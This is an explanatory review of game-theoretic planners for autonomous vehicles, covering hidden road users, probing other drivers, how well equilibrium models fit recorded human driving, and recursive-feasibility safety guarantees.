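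The researchers ran three versions of the planner, once with an empty road and once with a stationary car behind the crest:

| Version | Empty road | Stationary car behind the crest |
|---|---|---|
| "Hope" condition only | keeps close to its target speed | cannot stop in time |
| Same planner with a separate safety filter | brakes hard, then accelerates rapidly until the filter limits it again | stops just in time |
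| Both conditions in the planner | slows down early | stops in time |

The filter checks the chosen plan against hidden road users and overrides it if necessary. In the experiment, it did nothing for the first two seconds and then forced an emergency stop that the planner had not accounted for. Including the same check in the planner's search made the drive smoother, though both versions avoided the collision. The experiment was one-dimensional, with a known road shape and no steering, and Nyberg and colleagues do not report computing times.

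### When the assumptions are wrong

These planners require different things of the car, and they are vulnerable to different mistakes about who is hidden:

| Planner | Assumed speed of hidden road users | How they affect the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Fisac | up to a set limit, 15 m/s at the T-junction | the car must be able to escape once it sees them |
| Zheng and colleagues | constant, evenly spread from 0 to 10 m/s | more phantoms mean a lower speed limit |
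| Qiu and Fridovich-Keil | estimated from visible drivers' motion | they add to the expected cost |
| Nyberg and colleagues | 0 to 20 m/s | the car must be able to stop safely |

Nyberg and colleagues' braking fallback can be more cautious than Zhang and Fisac's choice of manoeuvres. On the crest, braking is the only sensible response. At the junction, a car that brakes too late stops in the path of crossing traffic, so it also needs the option of accelerating out of the way. But the braking fallback covers any number of hidden road users without singling one out.

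The assumed top speed matters most at the junction. The ego vehicle in the earlier example needed 2 seconds to clear the lane and could see 40 metres. A hidden driver doing 22 metres per second instead of 15 would cover that distance in 1.8 seconds, so unless the ego vehicle sped up, it would still be crossing when the other car arrived. Assuming a higher top speed would prevent this, but the ego vehicle would then have to wait for a longer view at every junction, including the many where nobody is speeding.

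If a visible driver brakes to read a street sign, only Qiu and Fridovich-Keil's planner treats the braking as evidence of a possible hidden car. This mistake may do little harm if the view soon clears, because the ego vehicle then follows the branch planned for no hidden car. But the parked van may still block the view at the branching time, and each new plan will again be based on the view clearing soon.

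The other three planners do not use visible drivers' reactions to locate hidden road users, so they avoid this false alarm but also miss real warnings. A car could combine the two approaches by keeping a fallback for the full reachable set and slowing further when other drivers brake. It should be more cautious about treating a lack of braking as a reason to speed up, since the other driver may not have looked.

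## Should a car act in order to find out what others will do?

A driver who wants to change lanes often moves over a little and watches the car behind. If that car drops back, the driver completes the lane change. The small move produces evidence about the other driver, and engineers call this *active information gathering*, or *probing*. In a contingency game, the car plans how to respond to evidence that will arrive anyway, but it has no incentive to act in order to get more.

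### What a probe is worth

In the go-or-yield merge, suppose the driver behind is equally likely to be willing to yield or determined to go first. While the ego vehicle stays in the middle of its lane, both kinds of driver hold their speed. If it edges over, a willing driver slows within a second with probability 0.8, and a determined one with probability 0.02.

Without a probe, the ego vehicle's best choice is to yield, at an expected cost of 3. With a probe, it sees the driver slow 41% of the time. A driver who slows has only a 2.4% probability of being determined, so the ego vehicle goes, at an expected cost of 2.44. If the driver doesn't slow, the ego vehicle yields, at an expected cost of 2.34. The weighted average is 2.38, so probing is worthwhile if edging over adds less than 0.62 to the ego vehicle's expected cost.

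A contingency game misses this saving because it treats the branching time as fixed, whatever the car does:

| | Stay in lane | Edge over |
|---|---|---|
| True expected cost | 3 | 2.38 + cost of edging |
| Contingency game that branches after one second | 1 | 1 + cost of edging |
| Contingency game that never branches | 3 | 3 + cost of edging |

If the plan branches after one second, the planner assumes that the car will know by then what the other driver will do, however the car behaves in the meantime. The car can stay in its lane, learn nothing, and a second later the planner will make the same assumption again. If the plan never branches, the planner assumes that the car will learn nothing whatever it does. A contingency planner might still edge the car over to make progress or to get the driver to make room, but it would assign no value to any information it gained.

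### Beliefs about beliefs

To calculate the value of a probe exactly, a planner would have to solve a *partially observable stochastic game*. Like a trajectory game, it has players, states, controls and costs, but the players may not know the state, which can include each driver's hidden intention. The game also specifies the probability of each starting state, the probability of each next state given everyone's controls, and what each player is likely to observe in each state. A strategy is a rule for choosing a player's next control based on everything that player has observed so far, and a solution is a Nash equilibrium of these strategies.

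Because the players observe different things, each has to reason about what the others believe. The ego vehicle has a belief about whether the driver behind will yield, and that driver has a belief about whether the ego vehicle will insist. A driver who is willing to yield but thinks the ego vehicle is only testing may hold speed, expecting it to back off. To interpret the driver's reaction, the ego vehicle therefore needs a belief about the driver's belief, which depends on what the driver thinks the ego vehicle believes, and so on without end.

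Even small versions have an enormous number of strategies. A player who chooses between two actions at each step and sees one of two things between steps has 128 possible strategies for three steps, about 2 billion for five, and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2002) shows that no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time, even when the players share a goal. Deciding whether the players have a good enough joint strategy for a limited number of steps is as hard as any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

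*Competition adds complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) proves that competition makes the problem even harder. A team with an opponent has to find a strategy and also check that no reply defeats it. This puts the problem in the class NEXP^NP, which adds to NEXP an imaginary device that answers any NP problem in one step. Allen's *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* obtains the same result for two competing teams of any size, under one definition of rational competition.

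These results concern the worst case, so a particular merge may be much easier to solve. But no general method can be fast on every such game, and practical planners all leave out part of the problem.

### One bell curve per belief

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space*, represent each belief as a Gaussian, with a best estimate and a spread. Their planner treats the spread as part of the state, so it can calculate how much a detour through a well-lit area would improve its estimate. To avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, they assume that one car's belief about another matches the other car's belief about itself. The planner then solves a series of linear-quadratic approximations, much as iLQGames does.

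The main test was a simulated race in which a faster car started behind a slower one and some parts of the track gave more accurate position measurements. The planner won about 59% of races against a planner that expected the other car to repeat its last action. It won about 57% against a game-theoretic planner that ignored future measurements, and that opponent collided nearly ten times as often. In one race, the faster car drove through a zone with accurate measurements, which reduced the safety margin it needed and let it overtake.

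Computing a plan from scratch took an average of 0.11 seconds in the race. Schwarting and colleagues report 100 to 200 updates a second when the solver starts from its previous plan. But the amount of computation grows with the seventh power of the number of players, so doubling the number of players multiplies it by 128.

The cars in this race were uncertain about positions, which a Gaussian describes well. But a Gaussian, like the beliefs in LUCIDGames, has only one peak, so it is a poor way to describe a choice between left and right. Peters and colleagues therefore consider such approximations unsuitable for their jaywalking pedestrian.

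### Hedging between equilibria

*MPOGames* (Drews and colleagues, 2022) shows the problem in a game with a single move. One player wants to reach −1 or +1, with a slight preference for +1, and the other wants to end up close to the first. If the players choose somewhat randomly, favouring better actions, the second player should aim for about 0.01, almost exactly the middle. A linear-quadratic approximation finds only one equilibrium at a time and sends the second player to either +0.55 or −0.55.

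One planner computes several equilibria separately, updates a belief about which one the other players are following, and chooses the control with the lowest expected cost.

This was tested in merges between one-tenth-scale cars, with ten trials for each pairing of planners. When both cars were set to yield, every trial failed because the cars stopped before the merge. When neither car was set to yield, eight of the ten trials failed. Every trial succeeded when at least one car inferred which equilibrium the other was following.

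A simpler planner that followed only the most probable equilibrium also succeeded every time. But when both cars used it, system delays made them repeatedly speed up and slow down as their guesses changed. The planner by So and colleagues drove more smoothly because its controls changed gradually with its belief.

This planner hedges against uncertainty about the equilibrium but does not probe to reduce it. Its solver, a standard approximation called QMDP, scores each control as if the car will know the true equilibrium immediately afterwards. In the merge example, it would therefore not choose an otherwise worse control just to find out what others will do.

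### Making the plan value information

In engineering, *dual control* means choosing actions that both steer a system and reduce uncertainty about it. The explicit form adds a reward for information to the planner's objective, such as the expected reduction in the entropy of its belief, multiplied by a weight. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related measure, the *mutual information* between the unknown quantities and the observations, as the usual choice.

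The weight is hard to set, because too high a value makes the car probe drivers whose intentions make no difference to its plan, while too low a value means it never probes.

Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, use a scenario tree instead of this reward. Their planner samples a few possible intentions and reactions and creates a branch for each. At each node in the early part of the tree, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the car would believe after seeing that reaction.

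The predicted reactions depend on the ego vehicle's controls, so changing the controls also changes the later beliefs and the cost of acting on them. In the merge example, willing drivers react differently from determined ones when the car edges over, and being able to tell them apart lowers the later cost from 3 to 2.38. The optimiser weighs that saving against the cost of edging over, so the car probes only when the saving is larger. To limit the size of the tree, the planner stops adding branches and learning from observations after the first few steps.

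In a simulated highway test, the ego vehicle tried to overtake a driver who might prefer either lane and might be distracted. In one run, where the driver was willing to make room, the probing planner overtook in 6 seconds, while a game-theoretic planner that inferred intentions without probing was still behind after 10 seconds. In another run, the probing planner approached along the middle of the road, which helped reveal the driver's preferred lane and left space to escape. It avoided a collision when the driver changed lanes, but all three non-probing planners crashed.

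Hu and Fisac ran 100 trials for each version of their planner, varying settings such as the collision penalty. The collision rate stayed below 15%, lower than the non-probing planners' rates but still far too high for a road. A planner with an explicit information reward also had few collisions, but its driving cost was consistently higher, even after tuning.

The simulated drivers followed a game model similar to the one the planner used to predict them. The simulation used a time step of 0.2 seconds, but planning took 0.48 seconds with one other road user and 4.03 seconds with three.

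### When both sides are looking

In these driving tests, only the ego vehicle gathers information. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets every player gather it. In the paper's main example, one drone chases another, and each has a camera that points in its direction of flight. The evader doesn't know whether the pursuer starts to its east or west. Without planning for future observations, it flees from the average of the pursuer's possible positions. When it does plan for them, it briefly turns to check one side and then flees in the right direction.

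The planner avoids tracking beliefs about beliefs by keeping 1,000 samples of the whole situation, including where everyone is and what each player has seen. It also computes a strategy for each player that turns any recent sequence of observations into an action. It can then compute what an opponent would do in each sample without having to identify which sample is closest to the truth.

This works only if the players compute the same equilibrium. In one failure, the pursuer expected the evader to turn right at the boundary, but the evader had found an equilibrium in which it turned left. Solving the game several times and spreading the samples over the different solutions improved both players' performance.

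Over 20 trials, the pursuer's average cost, based on its distance from the evader, fell from 12.58 to 9.97 when only the pursuer gathered information, but was 12.98 when both did. The standard errors were between 1.2 and 1.4, so these differences are uncertain.

A warehouse test gave a clearer result. A robot had to reach a task location while avoiding another robot, and could locate the other robot accurately only near a base station. Planning to gather information lowered its average cost from −0.02 to −1.76 over 70 trials, with standard errors of 0.34 and 0.54.

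In a version of the chase with obstacles, the evader did slightly worse when it gathered information, although the difference was within the noise. Krusniak and colleagues suggest that the evader remembered too few observations (six) to hide well.

The method is not yet fast enough to run in real time. In the basic chase, the 100 improvement steps used for each plan would take about 8.5 seconds per player. The method also assumes every player's objective is known, and the researchers did not test it on driving.

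### Who pays for the probe

The 0.62 limit in the merge example includes only the ego vehicle's costs. The driver behind may have to brake, and a car following that driver may have to brake harder. A planner that minimises its own cost will cause this braking whenever the information is useful enough to the ego vehicle.

In another simulation by Schwarting and colleagues, one robot has to observe a second robot, whose only goals are to keep a steady speed and avoid a collision. The first robot forces the second into a lit area to see it better. The same reasoning could lead a car to push a driver into another lane just to learn about them.

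A driver may also misread a probe. Half a metre of sideways movement could be a test of whether the driver behind will yield, an attempt to force a way in, or a distracted driver drifting. If the driver behind takes it as a challenge and speeds up to close the gap, the probe has made the situation more dangerous.

Human drivers communicate partly by moving, and a car that never did so might be unable to merge in dense traffic. Schwarting and colleagues argue that robots can help people understand them by moving unambiguously in the direction they intend to go. This favors slow, clear probes after a turn signal over sudden ones.

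The planner can also limit how far a probe goes. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) adds a safety override that takes control when a collision is close. With the override alone, the one-tenth-scale test car overtook aggressively and had near misses that triggered the override. The researchers therefore made the planner predict when the override would take control, so that the planner could avoid probes likely to end in an emergency manoeuvre.

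This version had no collisions in 50 simulated highway trials and 50 simulated intersection trials. Its driving penalty was 19% lower on the highway and 25% lower at the intersection than that of the safest version without an override. In five trials with the model cars, it planned ten times a second and stayed within the safety rules. In one matched set of trials, a version that did not probe drove too cautiously to overtake.

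Hu and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded human trajectories from Waymo's driving data. With the override on, the typical cost was 1.35 for the probing planner and 1.81 for a similar planner that didn't probe. When the probing planner also anticipated the override, its typical cost fell to 1.09. Probing can help even though a recording cannot react, because a driver who ignores a car edging over is probably not going to make room.

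Even with an override that prevents collisions, a probe can frighten someone or make them brake. The planner could rule out probes that it expects to make the other driver brake harder than a set limit, or it could add that driver's cost to its own. In the merge example, suppose edging over adds 0.2 to the ego vehicle's cost and 0.6 to that of the driver behind. A planner that counts only the ego vehicle's cost probes, while one that counts both does not.

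These experiments don't show how people would respond, because nobody was driving the other cars. Hu and colleagues note that data on human drivers are expensive and difficult to collect, especially when the cars interact. In Sadigh's earlier simulator study, a car that backed up slightly at an intersection did get people to go first. But the study measured how people drove, and they may have gone first because they understood the car or because they were wary of it. A planner that probes would need real values for the 0.8 and 0.02 in the merge example, as well as data on how often drivers respond by closing the gap.

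## Do people behave as these games assume?

A planner that uses an equilibrium to forecast other drivers assumes three things about them:

- Each driver minimises a cost function whose form the planner knows, even if it has to estimate the weights.
- Each driver expects everyone else to do the same, and knows their costs well enough to work out what they will do.
- All the drivers settle on the same equilibrium.

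In a leader–follower game, the drivers must also agree on who leads. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, point out that all these models require the planner and the drivers to agree on what kind of reasoning everyone is using. Simulated drivers that solve the same kind of game as the planner meet these assumptions automatically, so testing the assumptions requires recordings of real traffic or experiments with human drivers.

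### Drivers who care about each other's costs

The first assumption doesn't require drivers to be selfish. Psychologists use the term *social value orientation* for how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle *φ*. In terms of costs, each driver minimises

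cos(*φ*) × own cost + sin(*φ*) × the other driver's cost

The table shows the equilibrium of the soft-gap crossing with *k* = 1 when the ego vehicle is selfish and the other driver's orientation varies.

| Other driver | Angle | Ego's delay | Other's advance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 1.00 s | 0 s | 1.00 s |
| Selfish | 0° | 0.67 s | 0.67 s | 1.33 s |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.50 s | 1.00 s | 1.50 s |
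| Altruistic | 90° | 0 s | 2.00 s | 2.00 s |

Schwarting and colleagues tested the idea on 92 recorded merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. They learned the drivers' reward functions from the recordings, then estimated each driver's angle as the one that best explained the motion so far. Their baseline forecast treated the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with this baseline, modeling the drivers as selfish players in a game reduced the mean squared position error by 5%. Fitting a constant angle to each interaction reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%.

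Because these are squared errors, the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions fell by only about 13% with the best version, and by less than 3% with the selfish game. Most of the gain came from adjusting the model to individual drivers. The comparison did not include a predictor that adjusts to individual drivers without solving a game, so it is unclear how much the equilibrium contributed.

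The fitted angle also changes faster than a personality trait would. In one merge, a driver in the main lane looked selfish at 2 seconds, more prosocial at 5 seconds, after dropping back, and selfish again once the other car had moved in. Merging drivers were more competitive on average than the others, but this may be because their lane was ending.

Motion alone may not reveal a driver's orientation. At the crossing, a prosocial driver with *k* = 1 behaves exactly like a selfish driver with *k* = 0.5, who minds speeding up half as much. A longer gap benefits both the ego vehicle and the other driver, so the ego vehicle can't tell whose benefit the other driver has in mind. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises the same difficulty with collision avoidance, which is hard to classify as a benefit to oneself or to the other driver. A wrong label does little harm while the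 situation stays the same, but it may mislead the planner when the driver's own costs change.

### Limited reasoning and noisy choices

The second assumption is hard to satisfy for someone who has a second or two to decide. *Level-k* models assume that people reason through only a limited number of steps. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule without considering what others want. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver chooses the best response to a level-1 driver, and so on.

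Suppose that level-0 drivers at the soft-gap crossing keep their speed. With *k* = 1, a level-1 driver changes their arrival time by 1 second, a level-2 driver by 0.5 seconds and a level-3 driver by 0.75 seconds. These are the steps of iterated best response, so drivers who reason further get closer to the equilibrium of 0.67 seconds. But further reasoning doesn't help in the go-or-yield merge. If level-0 drivers go, level-1 drivers yield and level-2 drivers go, so two level-2 drivers crash.

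Another way to relax the assumption is to let drivers make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less likely. In a *quantal response*, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−*λ* × cost), so a higher *λ* makes mistakes rarer. In the go-or-yield merge with *λ* = 0.05, if the other driver expects the ego vehicle to go, they still go 0.7% of the time, because a crash costs 100. If they expect it to yield, they also yield 45% of the time, because that mistake costs only 4.

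Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, compared 25 models using drone recordings of a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, with 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians. Every second, they set up a game around each turning vehicle. Drivers first chose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a trajectory. The models were of three types, all with noisy choices:

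- Drivers choose the manoeuvre with the best possible outcome, or the one with the least bad worst outcome, without considering what others want.
- Some drivers choose in this way, and the rest respond to them as level-1 drivers. The fitted mix was about half and half.
- Drivers play a Nash equilibrium.

The noisy Nash models fitted the drivers' manoeuvres best when they assumed that drivers considered the extremes of what others might do as well as their typical trajectory. Most of the Nash models also predicted unseen choices better than the simpler models did, but the one with a single trajectory per manoeuvre predicted worst of all 25 models. Sarkar and Czarnecki therefore recommend a simpler model for planners that can consider only one trajectory per manoeuvre.

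These results support equilibrium as a model of whether drivers wait or go. They are weaker evidence about the continuous trajectories in most driving games, because all the models used simpler, non-strategic reasoning for trajectories. The comparison also included no drivers above level 1. The researchers set the weights on safety and progress by hand, so a driver who seemed to reason badly may just have had different priorities.

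The fit depended more on the situation than on the choice of model. When drivers chose aggressive manoeuvres, a model in which drivers do not reason about others did best on average. In every model, the fitted precision was at least ten times as high for drivers completing a right turn as for drivers preparing to turn left. Perhaps a driver who is already turning right has only one sensible option. A planner most needs a good prediction when the other driver still has a real choice, as when waiting to turn left across traffic.

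### Pairs of drivers in a merging experiment

Researchers who use recordings can't control where the cars start or see what the drivers do with the pedals. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, put nine pairs of people in a shared simulation where two roads joined at a point. Each person saw both cars from above and controlled one with a gas and a brake pedal. The cars travelled at about 10 metres per second and would collide if neither driver did anything. The researchers told the drivers that nobody had right of way and that they should keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. Each pair did 110 trials, ten for each of 11 combinations of starting positions and speeds.

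The starting conditions largely determined who went first. In five of the ten conditions that gave one car an advantage, the same car went first in every trial without a collision, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth condition, there was one exception. Each extra metre of projected lead at the merge point roughly tripled a driver's odds of going first. For the same projected lead, being 0.8 metres per second faster reduced the odds about as much as losing 2.4 metres of lead, because the faster car usually started further back.

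In most trials without a collision, one driver started by speeding up and the other by slowing down. This is good evidence for the third assumption, that people can settle on the same equilibrium without talking. When neither car had an advantage, pairs typically took longest to get off a collision course, and they had five collisions in 90 trials, the most of any condition. The whole experiment had 28 collisions in 990 trials.

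People's use of the pedals fits the first assumption less well. They held a constant acceleration for a while, then abruptly switched to another. Drivers who continuously minimised a typical cost function, with a squared penalty for departing from their preferred speed, would adjust smoothly. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that people choose a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it stops working, and advise caution about using game-theoretic models to predict drivers.

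This difference could mislead a planner. Suppose a game predicts that a yielding driver will immediately brake at 1 m/s², but the real driver waits a second and then brakes harder. After that second, the car is 0.5 metres ahead of the "yield" prediction and exactly matches the "go" prediction. With a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in position, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "go" from 50% to 96%, although the driver is about to yield.

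The experiment was simpler than real merging. Participants could not steer, and they saw the cars from above, which made speeds easier to judge. Each person also had the same partner in every trial, so some of the coordination may have come from learning that partner's habits.

### An explanation without equilibrium

In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) built an alternative from these results. Each simulated driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will be. The belief is based only on how that car is moving, so the driver doesn't have to work out what the other driver wants. The driver uses the plan and the belief to estimate the risk of a collision, and makes a new plan if the risk rises above a personal threshold. If the risk stays below a lower threshold for long enough, the driver returns to normal driving.

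The researchers fitted the two thresholds for each of the 18 drivers and simulated all 990 trials. The simulated drivers had 29 collisions and left an average gap of 4.8 metres, compared with 28 collisions and 4.5 metres for the real drivers. The simulated drivers also changed speed in similar blocks, and the starting conditions affected who went first in much the same way. But when both cars braked after a misunderstanding, one simulated car sometimes stopped completely, which never happened with people.

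The model shows that drivers could produce these patterns without playing an equilibrium, but it does not show that drivers actually behave this way. The researchers fitted and checked it on the same trials, and chose ten other parameters by hand. They also did not fit a game to the same data, so the results do not show which explanation predicts better.

### A game fitted to recorded drivers

Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, ran a more direct test. They used rush-hour recordings from four intersections in Washington, D.C., and fitted a feedback game to 819 vehicles. Each vehicle had ten parameters of its own:

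- Seven described how it drives alone: its preferred speed, and the weights on keeping to that speed, steering, accelerating, and reaching its final position, speed and heading.
- Three described how it interacts: the weights on keeping a gap and avoiding crossing traffic, and a delay in perceiving others.

The fitted game reproduced the vehicles' positions with an average error of 1.00 metre. This is weak evidence that the drivers were in equilibrium, because two fitted models without a game between self-interested drivers did almost as well, with average errors of 1.03 and 1.05 metres. In one, each vehicle planned around fixed forecasts of the others, and in the other, all the vehicles minimised their total cost as a team. With ten adjustable parameters per vehicle and a known end point and arrival time, all three models could fit the recordings.

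Differences appeared when the models had to predict vehicles they had not been fitted to, knowing only the starting states and routes. Each vehicle then received the average parameters for its type of movement and intersection. The table gives the average position errors from a ten-fold cross-validation:

| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 vehicles with another nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Nash game | 7.45 m | 7.62 m |
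| Fixed forecasts of the others | 7.78 m | 8.09 m |
| All vehicles as one team | 7.77 m | 8.04 m |
| SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator | 11.06 m | 10.68 m |

For vehicles with another nearby, the game's error was about 6% lower than that of the version with fixed forecasts. For the rest, the difference was only 1%. This is what one would expect if drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own aims, and it is the clearest evidence here for the equilibrium account. But the effect is small compared with the remaining error of 7.45 metres, which is more than two seconds of driving at the recorded average speed of 3.2 metres per second. About 90% of the squared error was along the vehicle's path, so the error was mostly in timing. Part of the timing error arose because the recordings did not include the traffic signals' phases.

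A two-second error can change which car goes first. In a separate set of held-out vehicles, the game predicted the passing order correctly in 7 of 8 pairs, but its inputs included where each vehicle would end up, which may reveal the order. Eight pairs are also too few to estimate a success rate. Siebinga and colleagues' results suggest that a simple rule based on starting positions and speeds might predict the order equally well.

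The predicted passing order also depends on which equilibrium the solver finds. Khakpour and colleagues use the equilibrium to compute how a conflict is resolved and do not claim that drivers solve games.

### Allowing for drivers who depart from the game

Modeling choice as noisy allows for drivers who don't always choose the best action, but Sarkar and colleagues warn that the precision parameter can lump together different causes of this behavior. A low value may mean that the driver is indifferent, has several competing aims, or isn't making decisions in the way the model describes. The ego vehicle should respond differently in each case. Quantal response also assumes that drivers rarely make mistakes that greatly reduce their own utility, which is reasonable for a driver who misjudges a gap but not for one who is looking at a phone.

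Level-*k* models depend heavily on what level-0 drivers do, because every higher level builds on it. Sarkar and colleagues give these drivers two modes. Accommodating drivers wait and non-accommodating drivers proceed, if that is safe enough. Drivers can switch modes, for example when they become impatient. A level-1 driver watches level-0 drivers' choices to narrow down how much safety they require. The ego vehicle then plans for a mixture of simple, level-*k* and equilibrium drivers, so they don't all have to reason the same way. Sarkar and colleagues found this effective in tests with two recorded traffic datasets and simulated critical situations.

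A planner can also rely less on the game when a particular driver departs from it. Suppose it initially assigns a 90% probability to the driver ahead following the game, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres around the predicted position, and 10% to a "none of these" hypothesis with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the car is 0.1 metres from the prediction, the probability that the driver is following the game rises to 98%. If it is 0.6 metres away, that probability falls to 37%, and the planner should prepare for a wider range of motion, up to the full reachable set.

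This lets the ego vehicle drive efficiently around predictable people and cautiously around others. However, it can lose confidence in its predictions only after a driver does something unexpected, so it gets no warning from a driver who behaves as predicted until the last second before a merge.

### Good predictions and good plans

A game can predict people poorly and still produce a good plan. In the go-or-yield merge, suppose the other driver has a 10% chance of going. Yielding is then better for the ego vehicle, with an expected cost of 3.8 compared with 10 for going. A planner that estimates the chance at 60% still yields, while one that estimates it at 3% is much more accurate but goes, because its estimate is below the 3.9% threshold above which yielding is better. Average prediction error does not show which side of that threshold a planner's estimate will fall on.

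The calibrated game had a similar problem in close encounters. Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles and shifted one vehicle in each pair so that the two would arrive at the conflict point within 2 seconds of each other. The game controlled both vehicles and replanned every half second. With parameters averaged from the fitted drivers, 43% of the 93 scenarios ended in a collision.

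Vehicles in the recordings rarely came close enough to crossing traffic for Khakpour and colleagues to estimate how strongly drivers avoid it, so they chose the weight on avoidance to meet a safety target. Increasing this weight tenfold reduced collisions to 12%, and adding a much stiffer penalty for near-contact eliminated them. These changes did not make the game less accurate on the recorded traffic, so the recordings can't show whether real drivers would brake as the safer version predicts.

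## What can be guaranteed about safety?

A higher penalty stopped the calibrated vehicles from colliding in simulation, but a penalty discourages collisions without forbidding them. Even a planner that forbids collisions and solves its game correctly cannot guarantee that none will occur.

### What an equilibrium leaves to the other driver

Suppose the ego vehicle merges from an on-ramp at 10 m/s, 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s. The two cars must stay at least 2.5 metres apart. In the equilibrium, the driver behind brakes at 1 m/s² as soon as the ego vehicle moves over, and the gap has shrunk to 2.5 metres when the speeds match. But if that driver waits one second before braking at the same rate, the cars collide about 3.8 seconds after the merge. The ego vehicle can't return to the ramp, which has ended by then, and can't speed up because there is a slow car ahead.

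The plan met every constraint because the other driver was forecast to help meet them. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* has a similar example, in which a driver tries to squeeze past and cut in at the last second. Braking could make enough room. Accelerating might make the driver give up, but it is safe only if that happens.

The 100 recorded on-ramp merges that Zhang and colleagues used to test their branching planner show what happens when a driver who should yield does not:

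| Planner | Collisions, recorded cars that cannot react | Collisions, simulated cars that react |
|---|---|---|
| Branches for several equilibria | 0 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium from the same table | 0 | 0 |
| Leader–follower equilibrium | 1 | 0 |
| Always expects others to yield | 1 | 0 |
| iLQGames | 5 | 1 |
| Potential game | 6 | 2 |

Replaying recordings is a harsher test than real traffic, because a recorded driver doesn't brake for the autonomous vehicle even at the last moment. The simulated drivers in the right-hand column always respond to it, so that test is more lenient than real traffic.

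A contingency plan depends less on a single forecast, but its guarantee covers only the branches in the plan. A plan might have one branch for a driver who brakes and another for one who doesn't, but neither covers a driver who slows down and then speeds up again. Zhang and colleagues' contingency planner avoided such a driver in the recorded merges by replanning. The minimum time to collision, assuming both cars kept their speed and heading, was 4.1 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the Nash planner. The contingency planner also penalises collisions instead of forbidding them, so the lack of collisions in the experiments doesn't prove that it will always avoid them.

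The guarantee also covers only the planning horizon. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 40 metres from a stationary queue and plans 1.5 seconds ahead. If it holds its speed, it will still be 10 metres from the queue when the plan ends, so the plan contains no collision. But the car needs 33.3 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², and after half a second at this speed it has only 30 metres left. The planner can still find collision-free plans for a few more steps because each of them ends before the crash, but after that no such plan exists.

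### Making sure there is always a next plan

A planner is *recursively feasible* if, whenever it has a plan that meets all the constraints, it will also have one at the next step, and therefore at every later step.

The usual way to achieve this is to require every plan to end in a *terminal safe set*. From any state in this set, the car must have a control that keeps it in the set. For the queue, the set contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop. Braking keeps the car in the set until it stops, and it can then remain stationary.

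With this requirement, the planner rejects the plan to hold speed, because a car 10 metres from the queue at 20 metres per second cannot stop in time. The car can hold its speed for at most a third of a second and must then brake fully. At the next step, the planner already has a valid plan, which is the remainder of the previous one with a little more braking added at the end. The optimiser may find a better plan, but the planner can use this one if it doesn't.

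In their review of contingency planning, Zheng and colleagues recommend applying the same requirement to every branch of a plan. They describe a merging planner whose plan may end in either of two terminal sets, one safely behind the other vehicle and one safely ahead of it.

It is easy to keep the terminal set safe when the only obstacle is a stationary queue. When other road users are moving, the set has to remain safe whatever they do within stated limits, as in the occlusion planners that always keep a braking fallback. A game planner could instead assume that the others will follow their equilibrium strategies, but then the safety proof holds only if they do.

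### A theorem for players who all follow the scheme

*Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* (Patra, Jain and Hota, 2026) proves recursive feasibility for a game in which small disturbances push every player off course. Each player plans a trajectory as if there were no disturbances, and a simple controller corrects any departure from it. If the controller halves the position error at each step and each disturbance adds at most 0.1 metres, the error never exceeds 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, or 0.2 metres. Two cars that must stay 5 metres apart can therefore plan to stay 5.4 metres apart.

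The terminal set is harder to construct in a game, because whether one player's final position is safe depends on where the others are. Patra and colleagues divide the spare room between players in advance. If two cars will settle 7.4 metres apart and 2 metres of that is spare, each car may use 1 metre without checking what the other does. Players tell their neighbours only a few totals, such as how much room their worst error could take up, and keep their cost functions and dynamics private.

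The theorem states that if the players' joint problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, for every disturbance within the bounds. The proof uses the old plan minus its first step, as at the queue, and checks that the shares still add up to no more than the shared limit. The conditions are strict:

- The dynamics are linear, and the disturbances have known bounds.
- Each player's own limits form a convex set, and the shared limits are linear.
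- Every player runs the scheme and communicates with its neighbours.

A linear limit can express "stay 5 metres behind the car ahead" but not "pass on either side", because the second rule allows positions in two separate regions.

A second theorem shows that the planned trajectories converge to an equilibrium and that the actual positions stay within the error bound around it. The theorem requires each player's cost to depend only on its own trajectory, which rules out the soft-gap penalty in the crossing game. Under this condition, the equilibrium also minimises the players' total cost, as a team's plan would, so the theorem covers only mild competition. Patra and colleagues report no simulations or vehicle tests.

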